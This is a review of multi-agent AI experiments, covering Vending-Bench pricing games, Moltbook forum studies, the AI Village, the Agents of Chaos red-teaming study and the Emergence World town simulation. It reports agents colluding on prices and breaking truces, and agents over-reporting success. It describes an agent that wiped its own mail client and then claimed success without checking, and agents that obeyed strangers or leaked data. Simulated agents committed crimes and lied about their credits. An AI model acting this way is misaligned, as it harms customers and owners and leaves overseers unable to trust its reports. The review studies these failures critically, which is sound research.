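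Results from the next models suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Unless Anthropic brought the old training back, something else must also produce this behaviour. General training to reach a goal is an obvious candidate, but nobody has isolated its effect.

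In July, Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one episode, which followed the Bertrand model almost exactly, all three agents bought drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch). Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke the most truces, with 11 compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In the July round described by TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200.

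An agent that breaks a pricing truce shows that its promises are unreliable, but it also lowers the price of a drink. Training agents only to keep their promises to one another could therefore make cartels more stable. The handling of refunds harmed customers more clearly. Opus 5 paid out a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

### Would they treat real customers this way?

Andon Labs' results are weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat a real customer. The game rewards only money, and the prompt encourages agents to ignore everything else. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, which made it easier to justify conduct that would hurt nobody.

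The agents' reasoning is more worrying than how often they misbehave. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, its reasoning was mostly about avoiding a penalty in the simulation. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude, explaining that "ethics and integrity matter more". An agent that behaves well because it expects to be caught may behave differently where it expects no checks. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives a model, so this difference needs testing too.

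Opus 5 also recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products. Anthropic had presented the same model as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because an average over many ordinary tests is a poor guide to behaviour in a year-long contest for money. This is a reason to test agents under the incentives they will have in use.

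Project Deal suggests that agents can trade fairly when the incentives are mild, but it can't show what the same models would do for a company with a sales target. A better test would repeat the Arena with a neutral prompt, or with refunds and fines that affect the final score, and see which behaviours remain. Researchers could also compare real shops' prices before and after their owners hand pricing to agents.

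Anthropic's pricing game without a private channel is probably the closest of these experiments to ordinary business. Companies already publish their prices online, and many would tell a pricing agent to maximise profit. Their agents could watch one another's prices without exchanging messages, so an auditor who searched only for secret conversations would find nothing.

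## What did agents do on Moltbook, and how much of it was their own doing?

Moltbook, a forum built for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote. Anyone can read what the agents write, but it is much harder to find out who decided what they wrote. Within days of the launch, people were sharing screenshots of agents that had founded a religion or claimed to be conscious, and researchers had started to collect the posts.

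### How an agent joins

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that stays active on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how one of them joins:

1. The agent installs Moltbook's instruction file.
2. It registers with a single request, and a person confirms the account by email and with a post on X.
3. It adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks that OpenClaw repeats on a schedule.
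4. At each heartbeat, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed, then may comment or write a post.

Moltbook's operators can therefore change what all the agents do by editing one file. At first the agents checked in about every four hours, and from 5 February they checked in every 30 minutes.

Owners can steer their agents too. Each agent has a personality file, which might include instructions to be witty or to promote a cryptocurrency. An owner can also tell the agent to write a particular post at any time, or use the agent's access key to post without a model.

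In its first days, Moltbook had almost no way to tell these cases apart. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the platform's database open to anyone. The database held about 1.5 million access keys. About 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and reset all the keys before it reopened.

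Moltbook later added stricter checks. From 8 February it limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and from 25 February it hid new posts until the agent had solved a maths puzzle. Solving the puzzle shows that whoever is posting can do arithmetic, but a person may still have told the agent what to say.

Moltbook is still running, but with far fewer agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 4.2 million posts, 19.6 million comments and about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. By October, the forum was getting about 10,000 posts a day but only a few dozen newly active agents. Meta has bought the platform, according to a Reuters report cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues.

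### Did the agents change one another?

Li and colleagues define "AI socialization" as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents. They exclude changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by the agent's own drift or by outside events. They looked for socialization in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days.

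One test asks whether the forum as a whole settled on certain subjects. A language model turns each post into a vector, a long list of numbers that puts posts with similar meanings close together. The average of a day's vectors is that day's centroid, and two days are compared by the angle between their centroids:

centroid similarity = (dot product of the two centroids) / (length of the first × length of the second)

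The result is 1 when the two centroids point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It stayed close to 1 after the first few days, while the average similarity between individual posts stayed low.

These two findings are compatible. If agents write equally often about ten unrelated topics every day, the daily centroids will be identical, so their similarity is 1. But two posts picked at random will share a topic only one time in ten, so their average similarity is about 0.1. Agents with fixed interests would produce this pattern even if they never read one another's posts, so we can't tell much about socialization from a stable centroid.

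The tests of individual agents are more informative:

- **Feedback:** Li and colleagues took an agent's posts ten at a time and checked whether the next ten moved towards the ones that had scored best. They moved no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores.
- **Contact:** After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.
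- **Lasting influence:** On any day only a few agents stood out for the attention they received, and their identities changed from day to day.
- **Recognition:** The researchers posted 45 requests for recommendations of influential agents or notable posts. Fifteen got comments, and only one got a valid recommendation.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents interact without influencing one another. But an agent can respond only to feedback that enters its context. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the checklist had no step for reading replies to an agent's own posts until about 1 March. The data in these tests end three weeks before that. More than half of all posts in the first 40 days also got no upvotes, so an agent's "best" and "worst" posts may often have had the same score.

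Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that agents respond strongly to social rewards and adopt the norms of particular communities. The two studies may have measured different things. Li and colleagues looked for lasting changes, but an agent may imitate a community's posts while they are in its context and then write as before elsewhere.

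Twelve days may also be too short to see agents become more like the agents they follow. Hashemi and Macy found this on Chirper.ai, but they measured it over a year.

### How often did a reply get a reply?

When one agent replies to another, it forms a link to that agent. Reciprocity is the share of these links that are returned, meaning that the second agent has also replied to the first at some point. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) measured reciprocity over Moltbook's first three and a half days, and *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 27,269 agents over nine days.

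| Source | Period | Links or pairs | Reciprocity | Human range cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | 70,145 | 19.7% | 30–70% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | 148,273 | 4.1% | None |
| Ning Li | 14 days | 68,207 | 1.1% | 20–30% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 1,151,825 | 3.3% | 22–60% |

All four values are below the human ranges, but the highest is 18 times the lowest. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers built their networks. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis of Moltbook, also raises this problem.

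Ning Li counted a link from one agent to another only when the first commented on the second's post. If the second agent replied in the same thread, the reply did not count as a returned link, although that is the most natural way to respond. The sample also held only 11.6% of all comments, and missing comments lower measured reciprocity. For example, keeping a random half of the links would halve reciprocity, because each remaining link that had a return link would have only a 50% chance that the return link was also kept.

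The share of interaction that was mutual depends on whether links or pairs are counted. In Holtz's network, 6,899 pairs of agents replied to each other. Each pair has two links, so together they account for 19.7% of all 70,145 links (2 × 6,899 / 70,145). They make up 10.9% of the 63,246 pairs that had any contact.

The human figures don't all measure the same thing either, since the 22% refers to people following each other on Twitter, not to replies. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting and colleagues (2026) say that comparisons with human networks are not very useful because agents have different motives. The comparison still helps answer the practical question of whether a forum full of agents produces conversations.

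Agents probably did answer one another more than chance would explain, though much less than people do. If the links in Holtz's data had connected agents at random, about 0.2% would have been returned. The actual share was roughly a hundred times higher. Even Ning Li's 1.1% is about eighty times what random links would give in that network. A stricter random comparison that kept each agent's level of activity would narrow these gaps.

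Most exchanges ended quickly. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments got no reply, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments answered the post itself instead of another comment. Most Reddit comments also answer the post directly, and *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of roughly 60%.

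Longer discussions had some back-and-forth. De Marzo and colleagues found that among discussions with at least 25 comments, only 13% consisted entirely of direct replies to the post, and half reached a depth of three or more. But a discussion with ten times as many comments was only about 1.3 times as deep.

### Governance and religion, counted by keyword

Zhang and colleagues also report that agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. They searched 483,065 posts and comments for keywords and found 99,952 mentions of governance and 19,988 of religion. The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets and a lobster god, and treated consciousness as a kind of moulting.

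These keyword counts measure what agents wrote about, not whether they obeyed the rules they discussed. Similarly, an agent in *Project Sid* could say "pasta" without believing in Pastafarianism. Crustafarianism's community had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, about 0.2% of the agents in the data. Nearly half of all communities became inactive within an hour of their creation.

In the same study, the quarter of agents that used the most language about identity and consciousness had 38% fewer conversation partners than the next-highest quarter. Zhang and colleagues call the overall result an "illusion of sociality". That describes the exchanges fairly, so "organised religion" is a poor description of the posts.

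### Repeated words and a crowded feed

In ordinary English, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second most common and ten times as often as the tenth. Holtz found that word frequency falls much faster on Moltbook. At that rate, the top word would appear about three times as often as the second. Brach and colleagues found only 170,419 different words among 23.2 million.

Much of this comes from copying rather than from agents developing a common dialect. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates, several of them advertisements, made up 16.1% of all messages. Messages that were not duplicates had few words in common.

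Agents on Moltbook widely used the phrase "my human" to mean their owner. It appeared about 94 times per 1,000 messages, and Holtz notes that it has no parallel on human social media. Agents could all have got the phrase from Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today", without ever reading one another's posts.

Brach and colleagues also checked whether this text would damage a future model trained on it. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, on the posts, its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of text from Reddit lowered the score to 21.4%, so human forum posts reduced it almost as much as the agents' posts did.

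The feed largely determined which agents met. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened when one commented on a post with fewer than ten upvotes, while 0.8% came from direct mentions. Even so, the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes, according to a finding by Wang and colleagues cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

Upvotes also rose less with comments than they do on Reddit. According to De Marzo and colleagues, a post with ten times as many comments got only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. The checklist may have contributed, since it included commenting from the start but upvoting only from March. The pattern persisted for months after that change, so something else must also contribute.

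A few hubs connected much of the network. De Marzo and colleagues warn that false information could persist and reach everyone, because in networks of this type even ideas that seldom pass from one agent to another can keep spreading. This theory comes from epidemic models, which assume that contact can pass on an infection. Li and colleagues found that contact had no measurable effect on what agents wrote afterwards, so the danger may be smaller than the theory predicts.

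A more visible weakness was that a few accounts wrote many of the comments. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments that Ning Li collected up to 5 February, and they posted almost all of theirs on 5 February itself. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Their share fell to 0.5% in the following days. One operator probably ran all four, although their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

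Three of these accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. The top post had 730,718 points, about 27 for every agent in the data. Another agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. High scores are therefore poor evidence that agents liked a post.

### Can timing reveal the author?

Ning Li proposed a way to separate autonomous agents from those that people prompt. An agent that acts on its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while people intervene at irregular times. The coefficient of variation measures how irregular the intervals are:

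coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

Ning Li counts an agent as autonomous below 0.5 and as human-influenced above 1.0. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The remaining 82% of all agents had posted too rarely to classify.

The idea is sensible, but invented examples show how easily the rule can go wrong:

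| Posting pattern | Coefficient | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent checks in every four hours and posts at a random half of its check-ins | 0.7 | Unclear |
| An agent posts every four hours for a week, then every half hour for five days | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| A script posts at intervals of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 996 seconds | 2.0 | Human-influenced |
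| A person sends the agent a text to post at nine every morning | Near 0 | Autonomous |

For the script, the mean interval is 1,000 / 5 = 200 seconds and the standard deviation is 398, so the coefficient of variation is about 2. A person is unlikely to have typed four posts a second apart. The third pattern is also realistic, because Moltbook changed the schedule from every four hours to every 30 minutes partway through the period covered by Ning Li's data.

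Real accounts show the same problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of the 40-day study period, and 99 had irregular timing. These accounts were plainly automated. The typical interval was under four minutes, and one account performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. Irregular timing therefore does not imply human involvement, although this isn't an exact test of Ning Li's rule because the researchers used a cut-off of 0.7 and counted comments as well as posts.

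Automation does not imply autonomy either. A person can write a script that repeats one advertisement, and no language model then decides anything.

Ning Li also compared the timing groups with other possible signs of human influence, including promotional language and the type of owner account, and found no significant association with either. Li interprets the timing groups and these other signs as separate aspects of human influence, but the result could equally mean that the timing groups don't measure human influence very well.

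### The outage as a natural experiment

The main support for the rule comes from the security breach. Because Moltbook reset every key, agents needed their owners' help to return, and Ning Li expected the human-influenced ones to come back first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

The dates make this result doubtful. The paper gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but its start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. A restart on 2 February would fit both the 44 hours and the data of Li and colleagues, who recorded nearly 164,000 interactions on that day and list none for 1 February. If Moltbook did reopen on 2 February, the "first six hours" began a full day too late.

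The paper also contradicts itself about who came back first. In another passage, it says that agents with regular timing came back before human operators did, because those agents needed no manual reconfiguration.

The outage may have created some of the irregularity. If an agent that posts every four hours had ten normal intervals and one of 44 hours while the site was down, its coefficient of variation would be about 1.5, and the rule would label it human-influenced. Ning Li's method removes intervals under one second, but the paper describes no correction for the outage.

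A quick return shows at most that an owner was paying attention, because the owner may have entered the new key and then left the agent to write without direction.

### Where did the famous posts come from?

Ning Li traced six themes that had drawn attention to Moltbook back to their first appearance:

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in share of posts after the outage | Ning Li's verdict |
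|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

The paper stresses that no theme came from a clearly autonomous agent. But only 15.3% of the agents it could classify were autonomous by its rule, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). At least three of the four would be irregular about 39% of the time.

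The fall after the outage is also weak evidence that owners drove these themes. The phrase "my human", which the paper attributes to the instruction file, declined more than consciousness or Crustafarianism did, so a theme can fade for reasons other than absent owners. Promotional posts also grew from 20% to 28% of the total over the same period, which would shrink the share of almost everything else.

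The search for first authors also relied on keywords such as "existence" and "awareness". Holtz counted only 45 posts by the end of 28 January, the day the consciousness theme first appeared. The first author to use such a word did not necessarily write or inspire the post that later became famous.

Tracing individual posts gives firmer evidence than the timing data. Ning Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. People certainly staged some of the content that drew attention, but the timing data can't show that they staged most of it.

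Zhang and colleagues also note that activity peaked during working hours in North America and Europe, which they take as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. But OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, and many people switch their computers on in the morning and off at night. Agents on those computers would be active mainly during the day even if nobody prompted them.

The number of people involved is also uncertain. Wiz's figures imply 88 registered agents per person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent per X account and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had no description and only the default picture, and one person can open many such accounts. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents.

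### How much came from the instruction files?

Zerhoudi and colleagues approached the question from the platform's side. They found 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared the forum before and after each of six changes. A limit on comments had no visible effect. The other five changes were followed by clear shifts:

| Date | Change in the files | What followed |
|---|---|---|
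| 5 February | Check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts that got any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on new agents | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Such posts fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle, and looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160% |
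| About 1 March | New checklist that put replies first and discouraged routine posts | Posts per day fell by 48% |

The researchers conclude that hard constraints work, and that soft guidance works only when it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. But each change reached all the agents at about the same time, so there was no group still under the old rules to compare them with.

The ban on cryptocurrency promotion explains very little of the fall in cryptocurrency posts that followed it. Just before the ban, a burst of bulk posting had pushed the forum to nearly 149,000 posts a day. Afterwards, total posts in "general" fell by about 80%, while cryptocurrency's share of them fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The number of cryptocurrency posts there dropped from about 24,000 to 4,200 a day, but it would have dropped to about 4,700 even if their share had not changed.

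It is also unclear whether the limits on new agents caused the drop in their activity. Posts per new agent hardly changed, from 3.8 before the limits to 3.6 after, but comments fell from about 29 per agent to less than one, even though the new limit allowed 20. The limit could explain this if a few hyperactive accounts had written most of the earlier comments. Another possibility is that many of the newcomers had joined only to post cryptocurrency transactions.

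The March checklist doesn't fit the conclusion well either. Its first priority was to answer replies to one's own posts, yet agents still took part in only about 13% of the threads they started. Posting fell sharply after a much softer instruction, not to post "just because it's been a while". The data end a few days after this change, so it may have affected replies later.

The links are strongest where the files' wording or defaults reappear in the agents' behaviour. The phrase "my human" is one example, and the choice of community is another. Every example post in the 41 copies used "general", and 63.4% of all posts went there. Many of those were automated cryptocurrency transactions, but excluding them, "general" still received about 38% of the remaining posts, in a forum with 5,400 communities.

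However, the files did not determine most subjects. Ning Li searched for phrases matching the suggested topics and found them in only 2.5% of posts. Other habits persisted through every change, so Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute them to the underlying models. Agents kept describing themselves as helpful AI assistants, and a classifier trained on human debates classified only 0.01% of the relations between messages as open conflict.

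### What the public record can't settle

When an agent posts that it has found God, the model may have chosen the subject after reading the feed. Or the owner may have written "you are a prophet" in the personality file a week earlier, asked for a sermon a minute before, or written the post and published it with the agent's key. The post would look the same to an outsider in all four cases, and in the first two its timing could also be the same.

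De Marzo and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify how autonomous the agents were, but they argue that there was too much activity for people to have plausibly controlled each interaction. Their argument is persuasive for millions of routine comments, but not for the few dozen posts that became famous, which a handful of people could have written in an afternoon.

Researchers could determine whether an owner asked for a particular post by checking the agent's logs, which would include the owner's messages and the context before each post. Those logs are on the owners' computers. A study could also recruit several hundred owners, record which posts they had asked for, and use those records to test the timing rule. Ning Li lists this test as future work.

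## What do agents do when left in a shared environment for weeks?

The logs of Moltbook agents stay on their owners' computers, but researchers who host agents on their own servers can read such logs. Three projects have used this access to watch groups of agents for two weeks or longer. One gives agents real computers and a new goal most weeks. In another, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six personal assistants. In the third, a startup left agents in a simulated town for 15 days.

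A long run can catch problems that are rare or slow to develop. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of permanently forgetting that it has a Twitter account, a one-day test will almost certainly miss the problem, but the chance of it happening within 60 working days is about 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Long runs also show how agents use their old notes, whether errors accumulate, what habits agents form and how they treat outsiders.

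Running agents for this long means losing some experimental control. Over several months, the operators change the models, tools and goals, and if the agents fail in May, nobody can rerun April with one thing changed. Repeats are also expensive. The longest-running of the three projects costs about $10,000 a month, so five parallel copies would cost about $600,000 a year.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI can do, opened the AI Village on 1 April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours each weekday. It extended the day to four hours in October 2025. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026), an outside observer's account, describes the Village after it had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours, or 216 agent-hours a day compared with 8 at the start.

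*How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026), by the project's founder, describes the harness. Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account with email, and a GitHub account for storing code. The agents talk in a group chat, which usually has one room for the best model from each leading developer and another for the rest. After every 40 actions, the harness encourages the agent to write down whatever it chooses to remember, then starts a new session with those notes in its context. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them.

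Staff usually set a new goal on Monday and send one to four further messages during the week. Some goals are collaborative, such as organising a park cleanup, and others are competitive, such as a chess tournament. Every few weeks the agents choose their own goals, and one agent built a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day.

Two early goals had results that people outside the Village could confirm. Metacast's *The AI Village* (2025), the description of an interview with Binksmith, reports that the agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event in San Francisco that 23 people attended. But until August 2025, anyone watching could write in the agents' chat. Binksmith says that viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. The agents needed the help at that time, so the viewers deserve some of the credit for these results.

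In November 2025, after the chat had closed to viewers, one of the agents' goals was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. Eleven days in, they had spent most of their time on publishing and login bugs, and had sent more than 120 marketing emails. According to AI Digest's log, there were "some early engagement signals", but the number of emails sent doesn't show how many people played. The log entry is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it might contain mistakes.

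Later models were more capable. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) says the Village's agents built word games and started a newsletter, and reports a meaningful improvement with the models of late 2025. It also lists persistent hallucination and unproductive loops as weaknesses. Better models didn't always get better results. In May 2026 the project's newsletter, AI Village, ran a post titled "More capable AI, less money raised", subtitled "It helps if your donors are human". This is poor evidence that newer models are worse at raising money, because changes in the agents' circumstances could also lower donations. The newer agents probably had no viewers in the chat to help them. By June 2026 they also needed staff approval before contacting a stranger, because earlier agents had often overestimated how much people would value their messages.

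It is still unclear how often agents claimed success they hadn't achieved. The newsletter ran a post on "errors, hallucinations, and lies" in November 2025. When Binksmith released more than a year of transcripts to researchers in 2026, one question he suggested was which agents over-report success the most.

The memory system is one possible explanation for false claims made without any intent to deceive. Kozobarich observed that when agents write summaries, they tend to keep their conclusions and drop their doubts. For example, "the website probably works" can become "the website works." Within a session, an agent can check its action log, but after several rewrites only the conclusion is left. Other agents may then repeat it in their own documents and build on it.

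The agents write handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned to guard against forgetting. Kozobarich found that the agents rarely go back to these documents. They don't point new agents to the guides, and they rediscover lessons that are already written down. They can also search the Village's whole history, but seldom benefit from it.

Agents help one another work around practical limits. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it can't see its computer's screen. It does most of its work by typing commands, and sometimes asks other agents to click things for it.

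An agent's failures in the Village could also come from a poor harness. To check, AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Over four months, staff noticed no major difference between the two copies. The comparison was informal and covered only one model, but it makes the harness a less likely cause of the agents' general weaknesses.

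### Six assistants and twenty researchers

The Village's staff try not to interfere. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead invited twenty AI researchers to find ways to make six agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the harness most Moltbook agents use. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account and access to a shared chat server, where researchers other than its owner could also message it.

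The setup was riskier than OpenClaw's developers recommend. They warn that the agents are not meant for several users, and that untrusted people should not be able to message them directly. Shapira and colleagues also let the agents run any command and edit their own instructions.

Most of the failures began with a person. In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so after the researcher approved what the agent called the "nuclear" option, it reset its local email client and lost access to its own mail. It reported success without properly checking that the secret was gone. Other agents obeyed strangers, revealed sensitive information, or accepted someone's false identity.

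Shapira and colleagues report that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and that agents shared damaging claims about a person. People started most of the agents' actions during the study, so it is hard to separate human causes from agent causes even for these failures.

The agents also resisted some attacks. The online version of the study classifies eight of its 16 cases as harmful, four as about the agents' community and four as defensive.

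The agents showed little initiative. OpenClaw wakes them every 30 minutes and lets them schedule their own tasks, but they rarely used these features to pursue a goal and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. One kept asking even after its owner told it to act independently. A simple instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took days to get right because the agent kept answering emails it had already answered.

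Shapira and colleagues claim that such failures are possible, which a single case is enough to prove. They did not try to estimate how often the failures occur. Twenty people looking for weaknesses will find more of them than ordinary users would, and the study doesn't report how many attempts it took. A single case also can't show whether Opus 4.6 is safer than Kimi K2.5, particularly since the two models ran on separate chat servers with different people.

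### Five worlds with different models

The startup Emergence AI created the simulated town. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of it, each with ten agents. Four copies each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents received New York's weather and live news and could search the internet.

Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. Agents could also propose laws, which passed with 70% support and could remove an agent from the world.

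The rules banned violence, theft and arson, but the prompts also made them attractive:

- **A reward for aggression:** Agents needed "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to get it, before adding that physical violence was criminal.
- **Profitable theft:** A thief could take up to ten credits from one victim, more than three times what each agent had at the start.
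- **Roles that called for conflict:** The agent Anchor had the title of conflict mediator, but its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", with "physical confrontations" among the means. Another role told its agent to take what it could and broker secrets.
- **A push to act:** The prompt told all agents that talking and observing without acting would cost them energy and influence.

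Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. Crimes also carried no punishment. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the published material and note in *Guardrails Between Agents* that reporting a crime to the police had no effect.

The table combines the researchers' report with crime counts from the company's blog post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

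| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, after about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | None, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |

The reported crime counts are inconsistent. For the mixed world, the blog post gives 352 crimes and the researchers' report gives 237. The report also gives two figures for arson by the agent Flora, 28 acts in one place and 56 in another.

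### Can the differences between models be trusted?

Some difference between the models is probably real. All the agents faced the same temptations, yet ten Claude agents committed no crimes in 15 days and ten Gemini agents committed hundreds. Akkil and colleagues report one run per world, though they say they ran each setup several times and saw the same general pattern. They don't say how many times. After one collapse in one run, the true chance of collapse could still be as low as 5%. After three in three, it would be unlikely to be below about 37%, and after five in five, below about 55%.

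The amount of crime in a world is a poor guide to whether its agents survive. The Gemini world had the most crime and lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and all died because they didn't keep up their energy. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found the same in their rebuilt town, with agents running on a newer Grok model. In three runs with identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. Most agents survived in the run with 33 crimes, while the other two, with four crimes in total, collapsed. In the first pilot runs, every agent died from lack of energy until the researchers added paid work.

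Those runs also show that a world's crime total can depend heavily on how one model responds to one paragraph of its prompt. Anchor, the agent instructed to create conflict, committed 90% of the 917 crimes in one set of runs and 86% of the 272 in another. Most were acts of intimidation, which the original crime count leaves out. The researchers had also made crime more rewarding, so the numbers don't carry over directly.

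Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the restraining influence of better-behaved neighbours, but a difference in roles weakens that explanation. Grok played all ten roles in its own world and only three in the mixed one, and Anchor was not one of the three. Role can't be the whole explanation either, because the Gemini agent that played Anchor in the mixed world committed only three crimes. A fair test would give Grok the same three roles in both worlds.

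The company's post also says that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, began to intimidate and steal when they shared a world with other models. The report traces this to one agent, Kade, which threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora had twice burned down its home. Kade committed these three offences over 4,122 actions in the mixed world and none over 1,826 actions in the Claude world. At the mixed-world rate, an agent would commit about 1.3 offences in 1,826 actions on average, and would commit none about a quarter of the time by chance. Kade's clean record in the Claude world is therefore weak evidence that the other models changed its behaviour, though the arson plainly gave it a motive.

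The worlds rank differently on other measures. To find deception, Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious statements and then checked them against the town's records. Claude agents had the most confirmed cases, typically telling several others that they had run out of credits and would shut down, although they still had credits left. A lie sent to five agents counted as five cases. The Claude world also ran for the full 15 days. Per day, it had about 1.2 confirmed deceptions, compared with about 1 in the short-lived Grok world.

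Akkil and colleagues say their results don't rank the models and that they chose cheaper models rather than each developer's best. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article on the study still ran under a headline that called Claude the safest. The results are reasonable evidence that these four models, as of early 2026, responded very differently to a prompt that made crime attractive. They don't show how a society of Claude or Grok agents would turn out under other rules.

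The agents also probably didn't need weeks to turn violent. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the makers think the agents committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But in the Grok world, the first punch came within hours and five of the ten agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, so a one-day test would have revealed the problem. The longer run did show that crime kept rising in the Gemini world but levelled off in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the mixed group may have learned restraint, but according to the company's post, seven of the group's ten agents died at that point, which is a simpler explanation.

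### What the three projects can establish

| | AI Village | Agents of Chaos | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4, later 27 | 6 | 10 per world |
| Length | Since April 2025 | Two weeks | 15 days |
| Main source of direction | Weekly goals from staff | Owners and visiting researchers | Roles and the need for energy |
| Repeated runs | None | None | "Several" per world, one reported |
| Comparison between models | Informal | None | Same rules and roles |

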